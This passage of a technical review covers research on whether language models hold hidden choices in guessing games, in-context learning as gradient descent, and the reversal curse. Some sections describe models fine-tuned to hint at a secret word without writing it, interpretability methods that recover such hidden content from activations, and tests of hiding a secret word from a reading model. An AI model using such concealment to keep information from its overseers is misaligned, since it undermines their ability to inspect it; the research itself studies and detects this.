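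$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes}\mid \text{asked about } i)=1$$

For instance, a player who picks 7 in six games out of ten and 3 in the other four would say yes to 7 in 60 per cent of runs and to 3 in 40 per cent.

Eleven of the 17 models had a sum below 0.05. Seven of them, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, never answered yes in 2,000 runs. The paper lists o1-mini at −0.005, which must be a misprint. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models answer no because a single guess at a number from 1 to 10 is usually wrong, which makes no the most likely answer. Reasoning models did no better as a group. DeepSeek R1 reached 0.64, o3-mini 0.205 and o4-mini 0.03.

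Two models had sums close to 1, Llama 3.1 8B with 0.98 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 1.085. GPT-4o answered yes 60.5 per cent of the time for 7, 20 per cent for 6 and 12.5 per cent for 8. But its sum varied with the range of numbers. It was 2.18 for 1 to 3, about 2 for 1 to 9, and 0.08 for 1 to 20. A sum near 1 does not prove that a model is holding a number, because a program that answered yes to every question with a probability of one in ten would also produce one.

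Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose an object and answer up to 250 questions about its size, weight and other properties. It contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and only 13.5 per cent of games reached the end without a contradiction. They attribute this to the lack of a stable hidden choice. Their own control gives reason to doubt that explanation, because 72.5 per cent of games still ended in contradiction when they told the model the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings. Most of the failures in this game must have another cause, such as losing track of comparisons in a long list of questions.

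In a third test, the model has to think of four numbers and then follow a series of instructions to copy, move and discard them. The instructions form a magic trick, so the last number left always equals one set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, got matching numbers in 26 per cent of trials, and most models almost never did. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning, succeeded in all 150 trials. But the trick works for any four numbers, so a reasoning model can make them up on its scratchpad when asked the final question and still succeed. Huang and colleagues also attribute R1's success to the scratchpad.

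### Why "I have picked one" commits a model to nothing

Since the text and the weights determine a model's activations and KV cache, the only random step is the choice of each token. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) applies this to secret choices. Suppose a model is asked to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". The software uses greedy decoding until the user asks for the number, and random sampling after that. Every run is then in the same state until the final answer. If one run answers 7 and another answers 4, the difference arose when the software drew the last token, so neither run can have contained its own number beforehand.

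A model could still hold a number without writing it. While processing "DONE", it could compute a 7 in its activations, then read it through the KV cache when processing later tokens. But it would then hold 7 in every run with the same text. Random sampling could vary the number only by varying the wording, for example if the model computed 7 after writing "Done" and 4 after writing "OK". When asked to pick a number, a model is likely to say it has done so whether or not it has computed one.

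The same reasoning gives a stricter prediction for Huang and colleagues' game. Since the text before each question is fixed, a model that held a number and reported it reliably would output "yes" for that number almost every time and for the other nine almost never. GPT-4o's "yes" rates of 60 per cent for 7 and 20 per cent for 6 do not fit this prediction. At a low sampling temperature, which makes the most probable token win more often, it output "yes" for 7 in 89.5 per cent of runs. That looks more like a held number, but a strong tendency to output "yes" when asked about 7 would produce the same result.

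In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's secret choice stayed the same throughout a conversation. The model secretly chose one of ten numbers or ten things, such as animals, and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the copy which item the model had chosen, so the question never appeared in the main game. GPT-4o's answer changed in 43 per cent of turns with numbers and 23 per cent with things. DeepSeek V3.1's answer changed in about 38 per cent of turns in both versions. Nearly every game contained at least one change.

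Luo and colleagues treat these answers as the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov objects that asking the question adds text and changes the model's state, so the answer shows only what the model favours at that point. He is right that a changed answer doesn't prove that a stored choice has changed. The results are still evidence against the idea that the models computed a choice at the start and used it later, because a choice stored in the cache would have been available to every copy. The models might have stored a choice and failed to use it, but then that choice had little effect on the game.

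Training can change the weights so that such answers depend more consistently on the opening text. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B to keep its probabilities for the ten items close to those it gave at the start. The rate of change fell from 37 to 14 per cent, although nearly every game still contained a change.

### Hangman with and without private notes

Baldelli and colleagues used Hangman, in which one player thinks of a word and the other guesses its letters. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model for its word. In each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates included the revealed word, and all fitted the letters on the board. A model passed if it confirmed its own word, rejected the rest and had not leaked the word earlier. In a second game, the model played a patient with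 a hidden illness, as in an exercise for medical students.

They tested two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, with 50 games per condition. The ranges below cover the four models:

| What the model receives from earlier turns | Hangman passed | Diagnosis passed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the visible conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation plus notes from one of four memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
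| The conversation plus all its private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| The conversation plus a short private note, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The existing memory systems mostly failed because they store facts from the visible conversation, which did not contain the secret. A private note usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the full reasoning needed. Among models that kept their reasoning or a private note, Qwen3-32B scored lowest in the diagnosis game, where it often told the user the illness. Without a note, the smaller GPT-OSS model usually rejected every candidate, including the word it had just revealed, while the larger one often confirmed several.

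Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no model working only from the visible conversation can both leave more than one secret possible and answer consistently. They argue that when two words fit the same conversation, the rules require different replies for them, but the model has only one set of probabilities for its next reply. The proof assumes that either word could be the secret after the same text. A program that always chooses "jazz" is a counterexample because it answers consistently, and the board still fits other words until the player has guessed enough letters. The proof does establish that the secret cannot vary independently of the text. Anyone with a copy of the "jazz" program could find the word by running it on the same conversation.

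### Content that never appears in the text

A secret trained into a model's weights can show up in its activations. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined 21 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give clues about a different word without ever writing it. The researchers looked only at the two formatting tokens that open each reply, and searched for groups of activations that were absent from the original model. They compared these groups with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one group had the secret word among its four closest tokens, and in 12 it was the closest.

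An instruction can also put content into a model's activations that the model doesn't write. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He asked Claude models to copy out an unrelated sentence and told them either to think about aquariums or not to think about them while writing. He made a vector for the concept by recording a model's activations on the word and subtracting the average for other words. He then measured how closely the model's activations matched this vector as it wrote the sentence.

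The match was stronger when the model was told to think about aquariums than when it was told not to, but both were above the level for unrelated concepts. In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the match faded by the last layer, so the concept was present in the middle of the network without making the word "aquarium" a likely next token. The prompt mentions aquariums in both conditions, and attention could bring in the concept from there, so the evidence for some form of control is the difference between the conditions. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) studies a related problem in what models write. It gives a model a secret word, tells it to write a story without hinting at the word, and tests whether a model that reads the story can identify the word. In some tests, the same model writes and reads the story.

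Lindsey had to decide in advance which concept to look for. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to list the concepts without choosing them first, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their Jacobian lens is a refinement of the logit lens. Earlier layers may represent a word differently from the last one, so the new method translates between them before it scores every token with the model's final matrix, $W_U$:

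$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The derivative measures how a small change in that vector would alter the final layer's vector at the same or a later token $t'$. Averaging over many tokens and a thousand prompts gives one matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer. Because of the averaging, a high score marks a word that the activations generally make the model more likely to produce at some point, even if the model never produces it in this conversation.

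In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers. As the count went on, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts" and "consciousness", until the last few layers switched to the next token. Neither the prompt nor the reply contained "halfway" or "done". The lens also listed "damn" when a model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, as in the aquarium experiment.

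Only a few of these word vectors are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the part of the activations that a small number of these vectors can describe. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning that it did not write out. They compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when a limited central store makes it available to many brain processes. They take no position on whether the model has experiences, and they note that the brain's workspace depends on signals looping back, whereas the J-space operates within a single forward pass.

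The lens works best for concepts that a single token can express, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Anthropic's work has had some outside scrutiny. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the work changed during their exchanges with Lindsey, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

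These findings are compatible with the failures at Hangman and number guessing. The unspoken words come from the prompt, or from what the model computes about the task, so the text and weights still determine them. Researchers could also use the lens to test the number game, since "7" is a single token. They could read the activations at "DONE", see whether one number stands out, and replace it with another. If the model's later answer changed to match, that would mean it had been holding a number.

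## Fitting a line from examples in the prompt

Suppose a user gives a language model the pairs "1 → 2" and "2 → 4" and then writes "3 →". If the model answers 6, it has used the examples, although its weights haven't changed. It can't have retrieved the answer from the prompt, because 6 doesn't appear there.

Doubling may have been so common in the pretraining data that the model uses the examples only to select a rule it has already learned. Or it may run a general procedure that fits a rule to whatever numbers it receives. Researchers often use line fitting to study the second possibility, because they can compare a model's answers, and even its weights, with those of a known method.

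### Gradient descent by hand

Take a rule of the form $y = wx$ with an unknown slope $w$. For $N$ examples, let the loss be half the average squared error. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the slope as follows:

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i-y_i)^2,\qquad w\leftarrow w+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-wx_i)\,x_i$$

The examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the slope starts at 0, and $\eta/N$ is 0.1. The first step adds 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.0 to the slope, so the prediction for 3 becomes 3.0. The line now falls short of the first target by 1 and the second by 2. The second step therefore adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = 0.5, which gives a slope of 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5. Each step halves the distance to the true answer, 6, and after ten steps the prediction is 5.994.

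### The same sum in an attention layer

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single attention layer can make the same prediction without changing any weights. The layer uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. It multiplies each value by the dot product of its key and the query, then adds up the results.

Each example is one token that holds both of its numbers, and the question is the token (3, 0), with the second slot reserved for the answer. The layer's weights pick out $x$ as the query and key and $y$ as the value, and an output matrix multiplies the total by 0.1. The question token then receives

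$$0.1\times\big(2\times(1\times 3)+4\times(2\times 3)\big)=3.0$$

Gradient descent computes 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) × 3, which is the same sum in a different order. It first combines the examples into a slope and then multiplies by 3. Attention multiplies each example by 3 before adding, so the slope of 1.0 never appears in its calculation. The same holds when $x$ is a list of numbers:

$$\Big(\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}\Big)x_{\text{test}}=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,\big(x_i^{\top}x_{\text{test}}\big)$$

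The weights contain a step size and a way of picking out $x$ and $y$, but nothing about doubling. Given (1, 5) and (2, 10), the same layer outputs 7.5, again half the true answer.

For a second layer to take a second step, the first must also update the examples. In the full construction, the value is $-y$ rather than $y$, so the first layer subtracts the new line's prediction from each target. The second layer repeats the calculation on what is left. The layers build up the negative of the answer, and a final matrix reverses the sign.

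| After | Slope in gradient descent | Targets left in the example tokens | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | 1.0 | 1 and 2 | 3.0 |
| Layer 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| Layer 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

These numbers assume that every example can attend to every other. In a chatbot's model, the first example cannot attend to the second, so its target would drop to 1.8 instead of 1. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, reports a proof that with this restriction the construction becomes online gradient descent. That method uses the examples one after another and may never reach the best line.

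### What training finds

To test whether training produces such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on a stream of random problems. Each problem had its own set of slopes and ten examples, with ten input numbers per example, and the loss depended only on the answer to the final question. On 10,000 new problems, the layer's predictions were almost the same as those of one gradient step at the best learning rate. Its weights also matched the construction, except in scale. When the inputs were larger than in training, the layer's predictions and those of the gradient step got worse by the same amount.

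Two kinds of learning take place here. Ordinary gradient descent sets the layer's weights slowly, over many problems. The trained layer then fits a line to each new problem in one forward pass.

Models with two or five layers did better than ordinary gradient descent with the same number of steps. They matched a variant of gradient descent that also adjusts the inputs between steps, so that directions in which the inputs vary a lot do not dominate. A model with an MLP before the attention layer could fit sine waves, because the MLP turns $x$ into features and attention fits a line to those. Models with the softmax and normalisation of a standard transformer matched gradient descent less closely.

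In ordinary text, $x$ and $y$ are in separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues supplied them that way, a two-layer model did only as well as one step of gradient descent. The first layer seemed to copy each $y$ into the token of its $x$, leaving only the second layer to fit the line. They could train this model only if the first layer had a softmax.

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) also found that a single linear layer fails when the distribution of the inputs varies from prompt to prompt. Ordinary least squares, the exact method for finding the best line, can handle this variation. Larger transformers come closer to least squares. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), a model trained on problems with 20 input numbers had an error of 0.0006 after 40 examples, compared with zero for least squares.

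### More steps on a scratchpad

If each layer performs one gradient step, the number of layers limits the number of steps. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) report in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* that a scratchpad removes this limit. They studied a model with one linear attention layer that must output the slopes themselves, and proved that without a scratchpad it can do no better than a single gradient step. Their formulas imply that, with $d$ slopes and $n$ examples, this step leaves a fraction $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ of the expected squared error, or 35 per cent for 10 slopes and 20 examples.

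With a scratchpad, the model appends its current estimate to the text as a new token. In the next forward pass, it uses the estimate and the examples to take one more step, then appends the result. In the worked example, the model would write 1.0, then 1.5, then 1.75. The number of steps it needs for high accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of slopes.

Huang, Wang and Lee also proved that training can find such weights if the weights start in a suitable pattern. In experiments with 10 slopes and 20 examples, training succeeded from random starting weights. The error was close to zero with 10 written steps and fell further as they allowed more, up to 40. In another theorem, they showed that the trained model can handle inputs with a moderately different spread from those in training, and can take more steps than it took in training.

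The benefit is the same as in the five-cup problem, but the tokens on this scratchpad are vectors of exact numbers, so they are more like the vectors fed back in latent reasoning than like words. Training also supplied the correct estimate after every step. The theorems therefore don't prove that a chatbot writing out its reasoning in English performs gradient descent.

### A context as a change of weights

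The line-fitting construction needs special weights and a special task. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer block, meaning an attention layer followed by an MLP. They proved that, for almost any weights and any context, the context has the same effect on the block as a particular change to the MLP's weights.

Let $A(x)$ be the attention layer's output at the current token $x$ without the context, $A(C,x)$ its output with the context $C$, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the MLP. The required change is

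$$\Delta W=\frac{W\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^{2}}$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$ cancels the denominator and leaves $W A(C,x)-W A(x)$. Adding $W A(x)$ gives $(W+\Delta W)A(x)=W A(C,x)$, so the changed MLP computes the same numbers without the context as the original MLP does with it.

The change has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a 14,336 by 4,096 matrix, the size used in Llama 3.1 8B, that column and row contain 18,432 numbers in total and specify a change to all 59 million entries. In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, so the equivalence also requires adding the vector $A(C,x)-A(x)$ at the end of the block. Dherin and colleagues checked the full version on a ten-layer transformer, and the layer outputs with the context matched those from the changed weights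 to about one part in a million.

An example with single numbers shows why this stores nothing. Suppose $W$ is 5 and the context raises the attention output at one token from 2 to 3. The formula gives $\Delta W$ = 5 × 1 / 2 = 2.5, and 7.5 × 2 equals 5 × 3. At another token, the same context might raise the output from 4 to 5, which makes $\Delta W$ 1.25. No single new weight works for both tokens, so the equivalent change depends on the token. The computer running the model never calculates $\Delta W$, and the stored weights stay the same. Without the context, $A(C,x)$ becomes $A(x)$ and $\Delta W$ is zero.

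On its own, the theorem explains little about learning, because it also holds for untrained models, meaningless contexts and networks without attention. The rank-one form is also unsurprising, since a rank-one change can always correct a matrix's output for one input vector. Dherin and colleagues also describe the changes from successive context tokens as gradient steps, but they acknowledge that any series of additions can be written this way.

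Their experiments are better evidence of a link with learning. On line-fitting problems, they compared the implicit changes with the changes from fine-tuning the MLP on the same examples. The two pointed in similar directions and reduced the error in similar ways.

They also calculated a single fixed change that approximates the effect of one context on many questions. The change worked better on new questions as they used more questions to calculate it, up to 100. Saving it would make a lasting change to the model, but so far the evidence comes from a one-block transformer that fits lines.

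### Gradient descent in pretrained models

One claim is that a transformer can run gradient descent within its activations on something small, such as a slope. A stronger claim, easily confused with the first, is that giving a pretrained model some examples in its prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the whole model on them. Dai and colleagues argued for the stronger claim in 2023, after finding that examples and fine-tuning changed a model's attention in similar ways.

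Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on a model with 1.3 billion weights and added an untrained model as a control. An untrained model can't learn from examples, so any similarity it shows must have another cause. They measured how similar the change caused by the examples was in direction to the change caused by fine-tuning, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

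| Text classification task | Attention output: trained, untrained | Attention pattern: trained, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | 0.05, 0.09 | 0.15, 0.11 |
| SST5 (sentiment) | 0.04, 0.07 | 0.31, 0.05 |
| MR (sentiment) | 0.17, 0.18 | 0.14, 0.16 |
| Subj (sentiment) | 0.06, 0.06 | 0.25, 0.17 |
| CB (inference) | 0.11, 0.04 | 0.25, 0.26 |

Deutch and colleagues' conclusion that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones is fair for the attention output, but on the attention pattern the trained model scored much higher on SST5 and somewhat higher on two other tasks. Most of the similarities are still low. The original study's measure of attention output was also unreliable, since it could score two random changes at 0.25.

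The order of computation gives another reason to doubt the stronger claim. In a forward pass, each layer depends only on those below it, but in fine-tuning, the change to a layer also depends on all the layers above, because the error at the model's output passes back through them. Deutch and colleagues tried a form of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns from its own error, and the average similarity in attention output rose from 0.10 to 0.17.

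Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) note in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the order of the examples makes no difference to a gradient step on all of them together, because the step sums their contributions. Language models, however, are known to be sensitive to order. They confirmed this on LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, by presenting eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent on the whole set, but not with methods that take the examples one at a time.

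They also object that the hand-built construction would need key and query matrices with more than 99.99 per cent zeros, far more than LLaMA has. This objection is weaker, because the same calculation could in principle use rotated coordinates, in which few entries would be zero. Their more serious objection is that the transformers in the line-fitting experiments trained only on line-fitting problems, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text.

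Even transformers trained for the task may not learn a general method. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns, and it did poorly when the targets came from a different distribution. On such targets, a network with a different design that was trained to carry out precise gradient steps had an error 10,000 times smaller. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites similar failures that Hill and colleagues found in 2025 in transformers that seemed to rely on patterns memorised from the training distribution.

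A transformer could also fit a line without taking steps. In the worked example, dividing the sum of $xy$ by the sum of $x^2$ gives the exact slope, 10 / 5 = 2. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a small transformer that uses layer normalisation to approximate a direct formula. Its training experiments suggest that trained models may arrive at more than one kind of solution.

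Pretrained language models can predict numbers from examples. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026), a paper on cyclone forecasting, cites work in which they equalled or beat traditional regression methods when given suitable examples. It also says they are handicapped because the usual training loss does not depend on how far a wrong number is from the right one. These results don't show how the models make their predictions. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) extend the gradient account to prompts that contain a model's earlier answers with their scores, and compare the effect to reinforcement learning. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

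### Induction heads and task vectors

Much of what language models do with examples may not require fitting a line. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described a simpler mechanism, the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Ms Okafor" and later "Ms", the head attends from the second "Ms" to the token that followed the first, and makes "Okafor" more likely. The induction head depends on an earlier layer that copies some information about each token into the next one.

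Given "1 → 2, 2 → 4, 1 →", a model could answer 2 by copying in this way. If the prompt ended in "3 →" instead, it would have nothing to copy. Copying and line fitting are still related, and von Oswald and colleagues suggest induction heads could be a special case of gradient descent. The attention formula makes this plausible. Suppose each word has its own direction in the activations, so that the product $x_i^{\top}x_{\text{test}}$ is 1 for identical words and 0 for different ones. The sum then includes only the targets that followed the same word earlier, which amounts to copying them.

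Hendel and colleagues reported another mechanism in 2023. When a model reads examples of a task, such as countries followed by their capitals, it forms a vector in its activations that represents the task. Adding this task vector while the model processes a new country, with no examples in the prompt, makes the model name that country's capital. Todd and colleagues found similar vectors in the output of particular attention heads. Dherin and colleagues connect these findings to the vector $A(C,x)-A(x)$ in their theorem. But the theorem allows a different vector for every token, so it does not imply that one vector works for many inputs, as these experiments found in trained language models.

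Task vectors fit the idea that examples often select a task the model already knows. In a 2022 study, Min and colleagues gave the examples random labels, and performance did not fall dramatically, so the models must have got much of what they needed from pretraining. Wei and colleagues later found that larger models do follow swapped labels, so how much a model relies on pretraining depends partly on its size. A convincing test of learning from the prompt therefore needs a rule the model is unlikely to have learned in pretraining, such as a line with a slope of 2.37 rather than 2.

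A task vector can outlast the examples it came from only if a researcher saves it to a file and adds it to the activations on each later run.

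## The same facts placed in the prompt or in the weights

A developer who wants a chatbot to know about a new product can put the facts in its prompt or fine-tune the model on them. Either way, the model can usually repeat them. The two methods differ more in what the model can infer from those facts. The clearest example is a failure researchers found in fine-tuned models in 2023.

### The reversal curse

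Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about 90 invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 of the celebrities the name always came first, for another 30 the description came first, and for the rest the model saw both orders in separate sentences. With 30 paraphrases of each sentence, this made 3,600 training examples. The largest version of GPT-3 then answered new questions about the first two groups:

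| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When tested in the reversed direction, from description to name, the model rated the correct name as no more probable than a random one. Using larger models, changing the training settings and showing the 30 celebrities in both orders made no difference.

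Berglund and colleagues also found signs of the problem in facts from pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. This evidence is less direct, because they did not know what text GPT-4 had been trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid answering questions about private individuals. Early Llama models without such training showed a similar gap.

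When "A is B" was in the prompt, models could infer "B is A" without difficulty.

### One model, two ways of supplying the facts

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two methods on the same facts, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents for 200 to 1,000 steps or put the documents in its prompt. For the largest datasets, the prompt held only one document in eight, because many facts appeared more than once and longer prompts made the model less accurate.

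Besides the celebrity data, they made three datasets from nonsense words, so that the model couldn't know any of the answers from pretraining:

- 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples. The test was whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp.
- 69 syllogisms. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should infer that all troff are yomp.
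- 2,200 short articles about a hierarchy of 110 categories. Lampinen and colleagues took its structure from real animals and objects and replaced the words, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes".

The hierarchy allowed four tests: rephrased facts, reversals, syllogisms, and categories for which the articles gave only the parent category. If the only fact given about gruds is that they are abmes, the model has to infer everything else about gruds from facts about abmes.

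Lampinen and colleagues also tried a third method. They had a model read the documents in its prompt and write out what followed from them, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data.

| Inference | Facts in the prompt | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing celebrity facts | Near ceiling | Near zero | Similar to the prompt |
| Reversing nonsense comparisons | Noticeably better than fine-tuning | Weakest | Best |
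| Separate syllogisms | Much better than fine-tuning | Above chance | Best |
| Rephrased facts in the hierarchy | Somewhat better than fine-tuning | Weakest | Better than fine-tuning alone |
| Reversals in the hierarchy | Much better than fine-tuning | Above chance | Much better than fine-tuning alone |
| Syllogisms in the hierarchy | Much better than fine-tuning | Weakest | Better than fine-tuning alone |
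| Categories with one known fact | Hardly better than fine-tuning | Poor | Still poor |

The near-zero score on the celebrity data partly reflects the design of the test. The model had to rate the correct name against three others, so guessing would give 25 per cent. The fine-tuned model had no useful knowledge in the reverse direction, and it scored below chance because it favoured names that had followed a description in training, whatever the question.

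Multiple-choice questions also test whether a model can recognise an answer, whereas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-3 to produce one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that these two abilities emerge at different points in training, so multiple-choice scores can't be compared directly with those from Berglund and colleagues.

In the hierarchy, fine-tuning alone produced some reversals. Training a model on "birds include eagles" does not by itself help it complete "eagles are a type of". But if other articles mention that eagles have wings, the model may connect eagles with birds that way. Real knowledge usually has many such connections, so the celebrity data probably exaggerate how often fine-tuned models fail in practice.

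The advantage of the prompt also has limits. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the model did much worse with the facts in its prompt. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with the prompt than with fine-tuning. The researchers didn't test reasoning models or models from other companies.

### Training on inferences made in the prompt

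The model wrote the added inferences in response to two kinds of prompt. One contained a single sentence, and the model wrote rephrasings and reversals of it. The other contained all the documents, and the model listed the consequences of one of them. These inferences contain no facts beyond those in the documents, but they state outright what ordinary fine-tuning leaves implicit.

Splitting the expanded documents into single sentences for training usually helped. Lampinen and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the loss. If a document has just said that femp are more dangerous than glon, the model can easily predict that glon are less dangerous than femp. The loss on the second sentence is then small, so the weights change little. On its own, the same sentence is harder to predict and changes the weights more.

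This method turns a question the model could not answer into one it has trained on, without making the model better at using its weights, so somebody has to anticipate the kind of inference users will need. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) raises this objection and instead uses reinforcement learning to teach models to reason in writing about facts in their weights. The skill carried over to facts not used in the reinforcement learning.

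A scratchpad can help because once a model writes out a fact, the fact is in the context window, where the model can easily reverse it. *Latent learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that can't answer "Who taught Aristotle?" unless the text first states that Plato taught Aristotle. But the model still has to retrieve that sentence. If it can only do so by starting from "Plato", it presumably has to generate the names of several philosophers and check each one.

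### Why the reverse direction is missing

One explanation for the reversal curse is the training loss. A gradient step on the sentence "A is B" makes B more probable after A. The loss doesn't depend on how probable A would be after B, so nothing pushes the weights to store the fact from B to A. Berglund and colleagues suggested this in 2023, and Zhu, Chen and colleagues describe the curse in similar terms in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization* (2025). *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, the two directions use separate blocks of a weight matrix, and training in one direction leaves the other block at zero.

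This problem doesn't arise when the fact is in the prompt. The question's tokens can attend to the whole sentence, including the name at its start, whichever order the question uses.

The loss alone does not explain why a model can't learn a general rule. Suppose the training text contains thousands of pairs like "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" and "Mary Stone's husband is Tom Smith". A model that learned the pattern could apply it to a couple that appeared in the text in only one order. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, tested this by training standard transformers on facts about thousands of invented entities. The training data gave every fact in both directions for some entities and in only one direction for the rest, and they tested the models on the missing direction.

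When each entity had its own embedding, the models could reverse facts. Wang and Sun scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.975, though these slightly overstate performance because each is the best test score from a long training run. When Wang and Sun replaced the single embeddings with two-token names, like a first name and a surname, accuracy was 0.0 per cent. The models that succeeded were trained with ordinary next-token prediction, so this training objective does not rule out learning to reverse facts.

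Their explanation is that transformers have trouble binding, that is, treating different appearances of an entity as one thing. It has two parts. First, a model recognises a name it reads in its lower layers but prepares a name it is about to write in its upper layers, and the two representations may have little in common. Second, similar names interfere with each other during training. Suppose an MLP layer produces the vectors $a$ and $b$ for two people, from hidden activations $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A gradient step on both changes $a$ by

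$$\Delta a=-\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}-\eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

The first term is the intended change. The second is a change meant for the other person, and it grows with the overlap between the two names' activations. If $\alpha$ is (1, 1, 0) and $\beta$ is (0, 1, 1), then $\lVert\alpha\rVert^2$ is 2 and $\alpha\cdot\beta$ is 1, so the unwanted term has half the coefficient of the intended one.

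Wang and Sun then changed the model to predict its own internal representation of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name. This model could reverse facts, but less well when it had more layers or when more entities shared a first name or surname. Adding a memory layer that kept the names separate helped a lot. The same layer made no difference in a standard transformer, which suggests that the mismatch between reading and writing a name is the main obstacle. Their solution requires knowing in advance where the model represents each entity, so it would be hard to apply to ordinary text.

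### Storing the fact twice

Other researchers changed the training task. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the model did far better on reversal tasks. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined two methods that hide part of a sentence and train the model to fill it in. One used BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions at once. The other gave Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary left-to-right model, a sentence with gaps and trained it to predict the complete sentence. For the simplest dataset, the researchers trained new models from scratch.

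| Dataset | Filling gaps, reading both ways | Filling gaps, left to right | Either method, if A is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple invented facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored near zero. In the last column, models succeeded only if training sometimes made them recover A from B, which supports the explanation based on the loss.

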